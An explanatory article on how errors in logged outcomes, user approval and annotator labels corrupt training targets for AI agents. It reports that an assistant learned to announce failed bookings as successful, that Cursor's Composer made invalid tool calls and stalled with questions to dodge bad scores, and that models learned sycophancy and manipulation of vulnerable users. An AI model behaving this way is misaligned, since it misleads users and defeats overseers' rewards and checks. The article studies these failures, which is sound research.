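# Errors in gold outcomes taken from logs, and training agents to reproduce past mistakes

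## How a logged interaction becomes a training target

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database, a code repository or a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. To train one, developers need many tasks and, for each task, a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Writing both by hand is slow and expensive. Shops, help desks and software teams already hold records of similar work by employees, customers and earlier agents, and each record ends with an outcome, such as a cancelled order, a changed file or a rebooked seat. A developer can treat that outcome as the right answer and reward a new agent for reproducing it. The weakness of this method is that the records include the mistakes that people and programs made.

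### The parts of a recorded task

A *log* is the record of a past interaction: the messages, the tool calls and the changes those calls made. The *trajectory* is the sequence of steps in one interaction, from the request to the end, and the *final state* is what the database, files or application contain when the interaction ends. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, a report on the customer-service agent of Meituan's food-delivery business Keeta, write a trajectory as

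τ = (x₀, o₁, a₁, y₁, …, o_T, a_T, y_T, z)

where x₀ is the state of the business at the start (the order, the delivery, any after-sales case), o_t is what the agent can observe at step t, a_t is its action, y_t is what the tool returns, and z is the business outcome at the end. Outside the trajectory stand the *domain rules*, the written rules the agent must follow. Many sources call these the "policy", a word that also means the behaviour of the trained model. Keeta's agent receives the rules as part of its input, because the right action for the same request changes whenever the business revises them.

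A *gold outcome* is a final state, or the state-changing actions that produce it, that a developer stores as the right answer for a task. The ending of a logged interaction becomes a gold outcome only when somebody decides to treat it as one. *Verification* is any check used to make that decision, whether it relies on the user's behavior, annotators' judgment, or a program that replays actions and compares states.

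Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund on headphones that arrived 41 days ago. The shop allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery, but the clerk misreads the date and issues the refund. The customer is content and does not write again. Although the refund broke the rules, every field in the order's database record is valid: the status is "refunded", the amount matches the price, and the payment went back to the right card.

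### From the record to the reward

To train an agent on this interaction, the shop must have recorded the messages and tool calls, and enough about the database to know what they changed. A developer then restores a copy of the database in which the order is delivered and not yet refunded, and sets the clock to the day of the conversation, because the result of applying a rule about dates depends on the day. Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk on the training work of the company Prime Intellect, describes the general recipe as starting from an existing end state, stepping backward, removing the solution and asking the learner to find a path to that state again. The recipe works well for finished code changes, because a developer can delete the new code and keep the tests. It is poorly suited to live services, since the training team usually cannot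 reset somebody else's backend, and Brown's remedy is a simulated copy modelled on production records.

Next, the final state is kept as the target. For the headphones, the target is an order refunded in full to the original card. Some current pipelines produce the change themselves instead of taking it from a log. The pipeline in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) executes a change in a live environment, records the effects on the environment's state, and uses those effects to generate tests that read the state back.

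The task also needs a request. Often the log has one, and the developer only has to copy or condense it. Where the trajectory missed its original goal, a language model can write a new request that the outcome does satisfy. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price cap. The agent failed the original task, but its comparison was sound and could serve as a demonstration for a request without that cap. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method that replaced the goal an agent had missed with the one it had reached. Ding's system normally accepts a rewritten request only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two different language models agree that the trajectory fulfils it. Together with a filter for badly flawed trajectories, these checks lowered the share of bad pairings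 from 5.9% to 2.9%. Rewriting the request fixes a mismatch between request and outcome, but it would not help in the headphones case, where "please refund my order" already fits the refund and the refund conflicts with the rules.

What remains is scoring. The new agent receives the starting state, the request, the rules and the tools, and a program compares the state it leaves behind with the target. In the simplest form the reward is

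r = 1 if match(s_T, s\*), and r = 0 otherwise,

with s_T for the agent's final state and s\* for the gold outcome. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system for generating agent tasks, judges correctness by this comparison alone, and the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, as *Counsel* (2026) describes it, compares final databases in much the same way. Under such a rule, an agent that repeats the clerk's mistake earns 1. An agent that looks up the delivery date, explains the limit and leaves the order alone earns 0.

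Developers can train on the same record by imitation or by trial and error, and they use the final state differently in each. *Supervised fine-tuning*, also called imitation, raises the probability that a model assigns to the recorded actions. Jiang and colleagues began training their model this way. They minimised the average of −log π(y | context) over the tokens y that the recorded agent had produced, where π is the probability the model assigns to a token. Tool results and business data entered only as context. The final state does not appear in that formula, but a developer may use it beforehand to choose which trajectories to copy. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts and raises the probability of those that earn reward. Brown summarises its core as A = R − b, where the advantage A of an attempt is its reward R minus a baseline b, commonly the average reward over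 several attempts at the same task. The update favours attempts with a high advantage and does not use the recorded actions. Imitating the clerk's log would teach the agent the clerk's particular refund call, whereas reinforcement learning would let it find its own sequence of actions that ends in a refunded order.

### Targets from human play and from random exploration

SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional video games from the images on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. It was trained first by supervised fine-tuning, mostly on recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) defines a task as an initial game state, a text instruction and a verification function, which is a program that detects whether the player has met the goal. People proposed most of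 the tasks after exploring the surroundings of a randomly chosen game state. To add more tasks from its logs, the team ran verification functions over all the human trajectories, found the points where a player had completed a goal, and paired each point with a nearby game state. It discarded tasks that a person could not finish within a time limit.

The player's purpose doesn't affect this construction. A player who picks up wood by accident on the way to a cave still produces a usable completion point for the instruction "Gather wood", as long as the function detects wood correctly. Purpose matters more in the recordings for imitation. Some players described their own actions after the session, and the SIMA Team warns that such descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent". The team therefore also recorded pairs of people, one giving live instructions and the other carrying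 them out, so that each instruction came before the action. A request reconstructed from a finished log has the same problem as the later descriptions, because it may describe what happened and miss what the person wanted.

*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects observations through random exploration instead of human play. An explorer takes random valid actions in two text-based worlds, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments), and records what the environment returns. The method filters out error messages and other uninformative text, samples the remaining observations for variety, and replays each path three times from the same start, keeping only observations that recur every time. Each remaining observation becomes a target. The agent reads the target, starts from the same initial configuration, and receives a reward of 1 if its actions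 make the environment return the same text, ignoring minor formatting differences. Exploration yielded 8,000 tasks from 2,560 episodes in ScienceWorld and 4,256 tasks from 5,120 episodes in ALFWorld.

Nobody would ask for some of these targets. One requires the agent to dunk flower pot 9 in flower pot 5 so that the water moves across, and another is a greenhouse with a running sink and an open, empty bee hive. But such a target can't be a mistake in the way the late refund is, because the agent is asked only to reach the target itself. The drawback is that the agent learns to handle its surroundings without learning what people want from it. Lei and colleagues leave that to a later round of reinforcement learning on human-written tasks, and their results fit this approach. For the smaller of their two models, the state-reaching stage alone raised success on ALFWorld's ordinary tasks from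 33.5% to 44.9% but lowered it on ScienceWorld from 23.6% to 21.0%. When ordinary reinforcement learning followed, the model reached 55.5% on ScienceWorld, compared with 49.6% without the state-reaching stage. *EnvLunch* (2026) uses a related warm-up for data analysis, in which the agent has to recover a randomly generated sequence of database operations.

In a shop's log, by contrast, a person asked for something and the business had rules about whether to grant it. The clerk reached the final state, which proves that the state is reachable. State2State needs only that proof, but it doesn't show whether the rules allowed the clerk to grant the request.

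### Wrong targets, ambiguous targets and faulty checking programs

Let A be the set of final states that a fully informed judge would accept, given the starting state, the request and the domain rules. A gold outcome s\* is a *wrong target* if it is outside A. For the headphones, A contains the database with the order untouched but not the one with the order refunded. A gold outcome is an *ambiguous target* if it is in A and A has other members. Suppose the headphones had arrived 12 days ago, the rules allowed a card refund or store credit, the customer wrote that either would do, and the clerk refunded the card. Both outcomes are in A, but an agent that issues store credit scores 0 if the program accepts only the clerk's outcome.

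Ambiguity is probably normal in software work. The code editor company Cursor builds an internal test suite by tracing committed code back to the agent request that produced it, which Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, calls a "natural pairing of developer query and ground-truth solution". Cursor uses the suite for evaluation, but a training set could use the same pairing. Jain adds that most developer requests are loose enough to allow many valid approaches, so the committed code is often one of several good answers.

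A *faulty checking program* is a separate defect. The gold outcome may be right, and the only right one, while the program that compares states gives the wrong result, for instance by rejecting a correct refund because its timestamp differs from the clerk's by a minute. *Agent World Model* (2026), a work on synthetic training environments, lists incomplete state updates, failed executions and timeouts among the things that can disrupt verification. It also objects that checks on state alone assume that success can be fully specified and is visible in the state. A programmer can fix a bad comparison, but this does not help with the late refund, since a more exact comparison only rewards that refund more reliably. The problem with learning from past outcomes is the wrong and ambiguous targets, which together make up the *target noise* of a training set.

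### What a past outcome is evidence of

In process mining, the study of organisations through their event records, an event log records the actual execution of a process, while a normative process model describes how people should perform it (*CONDA-PM*, 2020). The two can differ a good deal. *RapidProM* (2017), a chapter on a process-mining tool, compares an Italian municipality's log of 150,370 traffic-fine cases with the procedure as domain experts describe it. Some fines went to credit collection although the offender had made a payment. About 3,700 cases included a second payment that the described procedure doesn't include, possibly because the offender paid late and then again, or in instalments. The chapter lists several general reasons for such gaps, including an incomplete description, faulty logging and incorrect execution. A training set needs better rules if the description is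 incomplete, but a different gold outcome if the execution was incorrect, and the final state doesn't show which is the case.

Not every departure from the rules is a fault. Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Business Process Deviance Mining*, count positive as well as negative deviations from the expected course. The shop's manager may have approved the late refund by telephone, as the rules permit for loyal customers, in which case the clerk did nothing wrong. But if the log lacks the telephone call, the restored task lacks it too, and an agent trained on that task learns to refund late orders without approval. The clerk's correct action is then a wrong target for the request and rules stored in the task. A correct refund can also become a wrong target when the rules change, for example if a developer pairs a refund made under last year's 60-day limit with this year's 30-day limit.

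Past outcomes, such as a clerk granting a refund, are some evidence of the right answer because clerks mostly know their rules. But the strength of that evidence depends on the clerk's competence, information and freedom from pressure, none of which are recorded in the final state. Pressure also biases the errors in one direction. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes a rubric for service agents that grant a forbidden refund or cancellation after the user has pleaded or insisted. Customers usually apply this pressure to get a request granted, so logs from such agents are likely to err towards generosity, and collecting more of them will not remove the bias.

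One conversation that Jiang and colleagues inspected ended with a different kind of error in the log. A customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for desserts from one merchant and asked why the order had never been confirmed. The agent looked up an old, delivered order from a different merchant. The customer corrected it and the agent acknowledged the correction, but the next card on the screen showed the old order again. The customer clicked "confirm", and the system recorded the old order as the confirmed one.

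## What user acceptance shows about a logged outcome

*User acceptance* is evidence from the user's conduct that a result was satisfactory. The Keeta customer's click on "confirm" under the wrong order was about as explicit as this evidence gets, and the logged outcome was still wrong. Most evidence of acceptance is weaker, such as when users keep an edit, merge a code change, press a thumbs-up button, say thanks, or don't come back.

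### From a reaction to a label

A developer can use acceptance to choose which logged final states become gold outcomes. For example, a refund might qualify if the customer approved it or didn't reopen the case within two weeks, and a merged code change might become the target for the request that led to it. Acceptance can also be used as a reward that scores the agent's replies or actions directly, without a stored target. The systems described below use it this way, but both uses depend on inferring that a result is correct because the user was satisfied.

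The simplest way to turn user acceptance into a label is to record it as 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply, labeling replies with a heart 1 and all others 0. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. They then trained a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the probability of a heart, and used that estimate as one of the rewards for a larger model. A thumbs-up can be handled the same way. For code, Cursor tracks whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The absence of a repeat request takes more interpretation, because someone has to decide whether the next message is a complaint, a new task or a thank-you.

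How much such a label is worth depends on two rates. Let q be the share of logged outcomes that are correct, a the chance that a user accepts a correct outcome, and b the chance that a user accepts a wrong one. Among the accepted outcomes, the share of correct ones is

q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b)

which exceeds q only if a is greater than b. If users accept right and wrong outcomes equally often, the filter discards data and leaves the error share as it was. If they accept wrong outcomes more often, the filter makes the training set worse.

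### OpenClaw-RL: the next message as a score

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) trains the model behind it while people use it. After each action, the system waits for the user's next message or a tool's output. A second language model then judges the action in light of what followed and scores it +1, −1 or 0. It is instructed to give +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error, and −1 if the user asks for a correction, wants the action repeated or rephrases the same request. An ambiguous follow-up gets 0. In live use each prompt has only one response, so the score serves as the advantage, without a baseline from other attempts.

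Some messages also contain advice, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses this advice into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt, computes which words the same model then favours, and trains the model to favour them without the hint. Nearly every turn yields a score, but only some yield a hint. The full method adds the two training losses together.

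Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated users who worked on grade-school mathematics homework. A student wanted answers without bold text, numbered lists and other marks of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". No user stated their preference in the opening message, and training counted as successful once the assistant's first reply met the preference in three consecutive sessions. When the three users shared one model, training took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 using scores alone and 29.7 using hints alone. When each user had a separate model, it took 15.0 sessions, about the same as the 15.1 needed by each of two memory systems that leave the model unchanged.

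A few conversations were therefore enough to teach a manner of writing. But the tests did not measure whether the mathematics or the grading was right, and the student's preference shows how a user's wishes can conflict with somebody else's interest. The paper describes a student who wants to avoid the appearance of relying on AI, which a teacher would presumably want to know about. (The prompt printed in the appendix is milder, and forbids the simulated student to ask the assistant to hide its help.)

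Under these scoring instructions, an agent would get credit twice for the late headphones refund, once when the refund call returns without an error and again when the customer says thanks. If the agent explained the 30-day limit instead, the customer would probably rephrase the request, and the agent would get −1. The judge receives the agent's output and the next message or tool result, but not the shop's rules, so it couldn't detect the violation. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections and malicious instructions could poison the model, and they call for stronger filtering. But the headphones customer is sincere, so a filter for malice wouldn't remove that conversation.

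### Errors the user cannot see

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round, the users talked to the current model, and the best-rated and worst-rated conversations became training examples for the next. In one of the four environments, a user asks for a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls. Users tended to give honest reports of the error low ratings, and over the rounds the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it questioned whether the trip was a good idea or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

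The user leaves such a conversation satisfied, but the database contains no booking. A developer who filtered by user acceptance would store that database as the gold outcome for a booking request. This mistake is easy to catch because the log contains the failed call that the user never saw. Catching it did not remove the incentive behind it, though. When Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, the false announcements stopped, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

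Even when nothing is hidden, a user may not have the time or skill to find the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong outputs, which is the rate b. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. The program-writing model, for instance, earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. They judged outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. Approval of wrong outputs rose more:

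| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Later work casts doubt on the increase. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the reward models scored answers without seeing the passage. The answering model saw passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. Under those conditions, training could reward plausible arguments but hardly correct ones. Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model and other fixes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the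 newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't explain the original pattern.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the re-examination on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who cannot check a long text in limited time. Nobody in this exchange repeated the human study. The programming result, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems, has had less scrutiny.

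The middle column of the table is more relevant to logged outcomes and less affected by the criticism, because it shows how people judged models that had not yet trained on approval. These evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgments but still approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs. The figures cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so they may overstate the rate for easier work.

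### Errors the user gains from

The headphones customer can see the outcome, but the 30-day rule protects the shop, and the customer is better off when the clerk breaks it. Other rules protect third parties, as when a bank checks a caller's identity to protect the real account holder. Whenever such a rule forbids what users asked for, the correct outcome is a refusal, and users may accept a violation more readily than a correct refusal. In that case, b is greater than a.

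Suppose 100 customers ask for a late refund, and the clerks correctly refuse 90 and wrongly pay 10. Half of the refused customers ask again, and none of the paid ones do. A filter that keeps only conversations without a repeat request retains 45 correct refusals and 10 wrong refunds, so the share of wrong training targets rises from 10% to 18%. The filter raises this share whenever refused customers ask again more often than paid ones.

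There is some evidence of this from chatbots. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, since users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Removing such examples with a lightweight safety classifier helped only marginally, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and used a separate safety reward to offset the bias. A shop could likewise add a separate check against its refund rules, but then that check, rather than the user's acceptance, would verify the outcome. The size of the effect in customer service is unknown, because refusing an unsafe chat request differs somewhat from refusing a refund.

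### Late harm and silent users

A user's reaction can only reflect what they know at the time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline.

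Sharma and colleagues also describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, to partners or relatives for example, and often regretted it at once, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". An agent's log of such a case would end with a sent message, probably just after an approval. The data do not link individual thumbs-ups to later regrets, so we can't tell how often one followed the other. The count of regrets is a minimum, because the method could only detect those that users expressed in the same conversation. In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and most went on believing them, so waiting longer for a complaint would not have exposed those errors.

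Most users never react, and only 0.1% of replies have hearts, so the label 0 covers nearly every reply, including many that must have been good. The hearts also cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them as a friendly way to end a conversation. A training set filtered by hearts would contain very little about refunds. Treating silence as approval would instead label some bad replies as good, because customers who have given up are silent too.

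Even a small number of users can affect what a model learns through their reactions. In another of their environments, Williams and colleagues simulated therapy-like conversations in which 2% of users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from the context and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it treated the rest appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Because all of the users were simulated, the experiment is limited evidence about real populations, but it shows that a model can receive a good average rating while behaving badly towards a small group.

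### Products trained on live reactions

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and the account does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update included changes to memory and newer data.

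Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it reviewed the model. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and released the update, then began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Approval was both a training signal and part of the release test, so both could fail to screen out behaviour that pleased users at the expense of their interests.

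Han and colleagues saw a milder effect at Meta when they compared a baseline model with two versions trained partly on P[Love], a model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a heart. They gave each version at least a million prompts from real users. With a small weight on P[Love], the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a larger weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. In the training data, replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart. The share of such replies rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the more strongly trained version, which sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row while the user was still writing to it.

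Cursor has gone further in training on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its coding model, Composer, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

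Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples did not count against it. Cursor now includes those examples as failures. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor found this through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

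Both exploits worked because a missing label was better than a bad one. A set of logged outcomes has the same flaw if it includes only accepted ones. A clerk who passes every difficult customer to a colleague will have no rejected outcomes on record, and a developer who selects records by acceptance may wrongly conclude that this clerk is the best in the shop.

Jackson and colleagues see an advantage in real users, because people trying to get work done object when a model cheats, whereas cheating in a simulation just raises the score. They add that the reward must capture what users want. That is a reasonable hope for programmers, who have to keep working with the code. In the late refund case, a reward that matched the customer's wishes exactly could still teach the agent to break the rule.

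### The case for acceptance data

Acceptance data comes from real requests, and it is plentiful and inexpensive to collect because users produce it while doing something else. Jackson and colleagues point out that the computer on which a coding agent works is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that training on actual use removes the error a simulated user would introduce. Similarly, annotators working from written guidelines may have different priorities from the people who made the requests.

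Developers can also test an acceptance signal against what users do later. Han and colleagues examined whether a new user's early reactions predicted that they would still be active in the second week, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

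These are good results for a signal of satisfaction, but they are weaker evidence of correctness. The same team found P[Love] poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and people may well return to an assistant that flatters them. A more useful check on a logged outcome is whether someone later acts to reverse it, as when a programmer reverts an edit or a traveller calls from the airport about a missing ticket. A developer who waits to see whether this happens before storing a gold outcome can remove some errors that an immediate thumbs-up would miss.

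User acceptance is useful evidence about a logged outcome as long as the person who accepted it is eventually harmed by any mistake and notices it. A programmer who keeps an edit for months, runs it daily and has to repair it when it breaks is a fairly good judge of that edit. A customer who was wrongly given a refund for headphones has no reason to come back, however long the shop waits, and the error will be found only if somebody compares the delivery date with the refund rule.

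## How people and model judges label final states

A developer can pay people to compare the delivery date with the refund rule, or prompt a language model to act as the judge. The person or model can label an existing final state, or write down the correct one in advance so that a program can compare an agent's result with it. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench is a well-documented case of people writing gold outcomes in advance, partly by editing what an agent had done.

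### How tau-bench got its gold outcomes

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each task contains an instruction for a customer, played by a language model, and the database changes a correct agent would make. The scoring program accepts only one final database for each task, so each instruction had to allow only one outcome. If an instruction left out the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might name a different card in every trial.

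An author therefore wrote a first instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the trajectory and revised the instruction, repeating this until the instruction seemed unambiguous. In one finished task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The instruction adds that if the shop allows only one of these, the customer prefers whichever saves the most money. The authors could write the gold outcome by copying the agent's logged actions and editing them, which they found easier than writing from scratch. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task with zero or low success.

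This inspection is good at finding typos, preferences that the gold outcome ignores, and instructions that lead to different results in different trials, because all of these make the agent fail. But it missed some problems. Yao and colleagues later read 40 failed retail runs by a GPT-4o agent, traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions, and fixed them.

But a success rate only measures how often the agent and the gold outcome agree, so it cannot reveal a mistake they share. Suppose the late headphones refund were a retail task, the trial agent misread the date, and the annotator copied its refund into the gold outcome. If the agent repeats the mistake in 36 of 40 trials, the task has a success rate of 90% and nobody inspects it. If the annotator had recorded the correct refusal, the rate would have been 10% and someone would have inspected the task. Yao and colleagues acknowledge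 an "implicit bias" from using one model's agent to tune the instructions, and later audits changed some of the benchmark's gold outcomes.

### Editing an existing answer

People who see a value before making their own judgment tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect in grammatical annotation, in which annotators mark each word's part of speech and its relation to another word. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch and a second reviewed the result, while two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that does the same analysis.

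Both parsers attached and labelled about 82% of words correctly when scored against the annotations that a student had started, but 89% and 88% when scored against the corrected versions of their own output. The reviewers had evidently kept many parser choices that a person starting from scratch would not have made. Some of those choices were defensible, but the fifth student, who ranked the versions without knowing their origin, preferred the human-started one in 57% to 64% of disagreements. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the two parsers made.

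The evidence is mixed. Berzak and colleagues were extending a 1993 study for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated sentences. That study found that correcting a program's output was faster than annotating from scratch and produced better, more consistent annotations. Whether editing helps or hurts probably depends on how good the first version is and how easily a reviewer can see its errors.

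Violations of a written rule seem to be especially hard to spot. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules about what to count, although every screen displayed those rules. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. When participants had to type in the right value for each figure they marked as wrong, they marked fewer figures, both incorrect and correct.

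The late refund is the kind of error these participants usually missed, because the amount and the card are right and only the rule is broken. But Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so participants may have missed some errors because the rules were difficult rather than because the suggested figure influenced them.

### Errors in expert-written database queries

Experts who write their own answers also make mistakes, and the best measurements of these mistakes come from text-to-SQL. In a text-to-SQL task, a model receives a question and a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard database query language. The gold outcome is the result of running a query that an expert has already written for the same question. Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two widely used benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and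 Leaderboards*.

For each question, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model first wrote small test queries, ran them against the database and reported anything suspicious about the expert's answer. Two of the four auditors then independently checked every reported problem, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed. The auditors then searched the same databases for more instances of the errors they had found. For BIRD, they also added 161 errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise, most of which the agent had found as well.

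They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD's Mini-Dev subset (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider examples with public answers (62.8%). Experts had already reviewed both sets. Spider's makers had corrected 45% of their examples in a first round of validation and 5% in a second, and probably took the drop as a sign that few errors remained.

In both sets, the most common problem was a misunderstanding of the data. Several BIRD queries about schools also counted school districts, because the annotators had marked the column that distinguishes schools from districts as not useful. Other mistakes involved outside knowledge. One query used enrolment from kindergarten to grade 12 to answer a question about grades 1 to 12, and a Spider query about weather swapped latitude and longitude. All of these queries run without an error message.

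The overall error rates include ambiguous questions as well as wrong targets. Jin and Zhu counted a question as faulty if it allowed several reasonable readings, which was true of 78 BIRD examples and 18 Spider examples. At least 37% of the BIRD examples and 48% of the Spider examples contain a mistake of another kind. The share of wrong gold outcomes is somewhat lower than the share of wrong queries, because a wrong query can return the right result by chance. When the auditors corrected a separate sample of BIRD questions, they had to change the data in six cases so that wrong queries would no longer produce the same result as right ones.

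That sample was 100 questions from BIRD's full development set, and the auditors corrected 48 of them. They then tested 16 text-to-SQL agents on the original and corrected versions. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The original and corrected rankings had a correlation of only 0.32 (1 would mean identical order), too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 agents. With 100 questions, small gaps between agents could be noise, but a 19-point rise is unlikely to be.

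On 12 questions, CHESS was first marked wrong, then marked right after the auditors changed only the expert's query. In 11 of these, its own query matched the corrected one, so it had been losing credit for correct work. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two questions after the correction because, like the annotator, it had not removed duplicates before counting.

Other auditors have found fewer errors in BIRD. Arcwise's 161 errors are 32% of Mini-Dev, and *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a manual revision of 412 of the 1,534 examples in the development set, or 27%. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), which corrects the data before training on it, also drops questions that the database cannot answer, such as one about discontinued products when no column records whether a product is still on sale. The rates differ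 partly because the audits used different samples and counted different things as errors, and probably also because some auditors looked harder than others. These rates can't be applied to refunds, because a clerk applies the same few rules every day, while a SQL annotator may be new to the database. But they do show that a quarter to a half of the answers can be wrong even when the annotators have expertise, a second person reviews the work and the queries run.

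### Inferring the final state from a transcript

Model judges cost much less than experts, and some can work without a database. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's proxy state-based evaluation method. People first write a scenario with the user's goal, the starting facts, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. Language models simulate the user and the tools. After each tool call, another model reads the whole interaction so far and records what the database would contain, counting a change only if the tool reported success. At the end, a judge compares this inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the user or the agent was at fault.

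This approach is attractive because it saves engineering work. AppWorld, a benchmark with a working simulated backend, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build. The approach might also help with old logs that contain messages and tool calls but no copy of the final database.

Chuang and colleagues report that human experts and the model judges agree more than 90% of the time. In their detailed results, two experts and the judge all gave the same label for goal completion in 82.7% of conversations. All three agreed in 94.7% of conversations on each of two checks for whether the simulated user or tools had invented facts. The three figures average 90.7%, which may be the source of the headline number. The 82.7% figure is the relevant one for gold outcomes, although some of the disagreement could be between the two experts. The percentages also don't fit the stated sample of 50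 conversations, which would make each percentage a multiple of 2. In a separate check of 50 inferred states, the majority of three annotators judged 92% correct.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the judge, the measured success rates of five agents fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking is enough for choosing between agents, but PayPal also trained agents on the conversations that the judge had passed. Labels that depend on the choice of judge add noise to those training targets.

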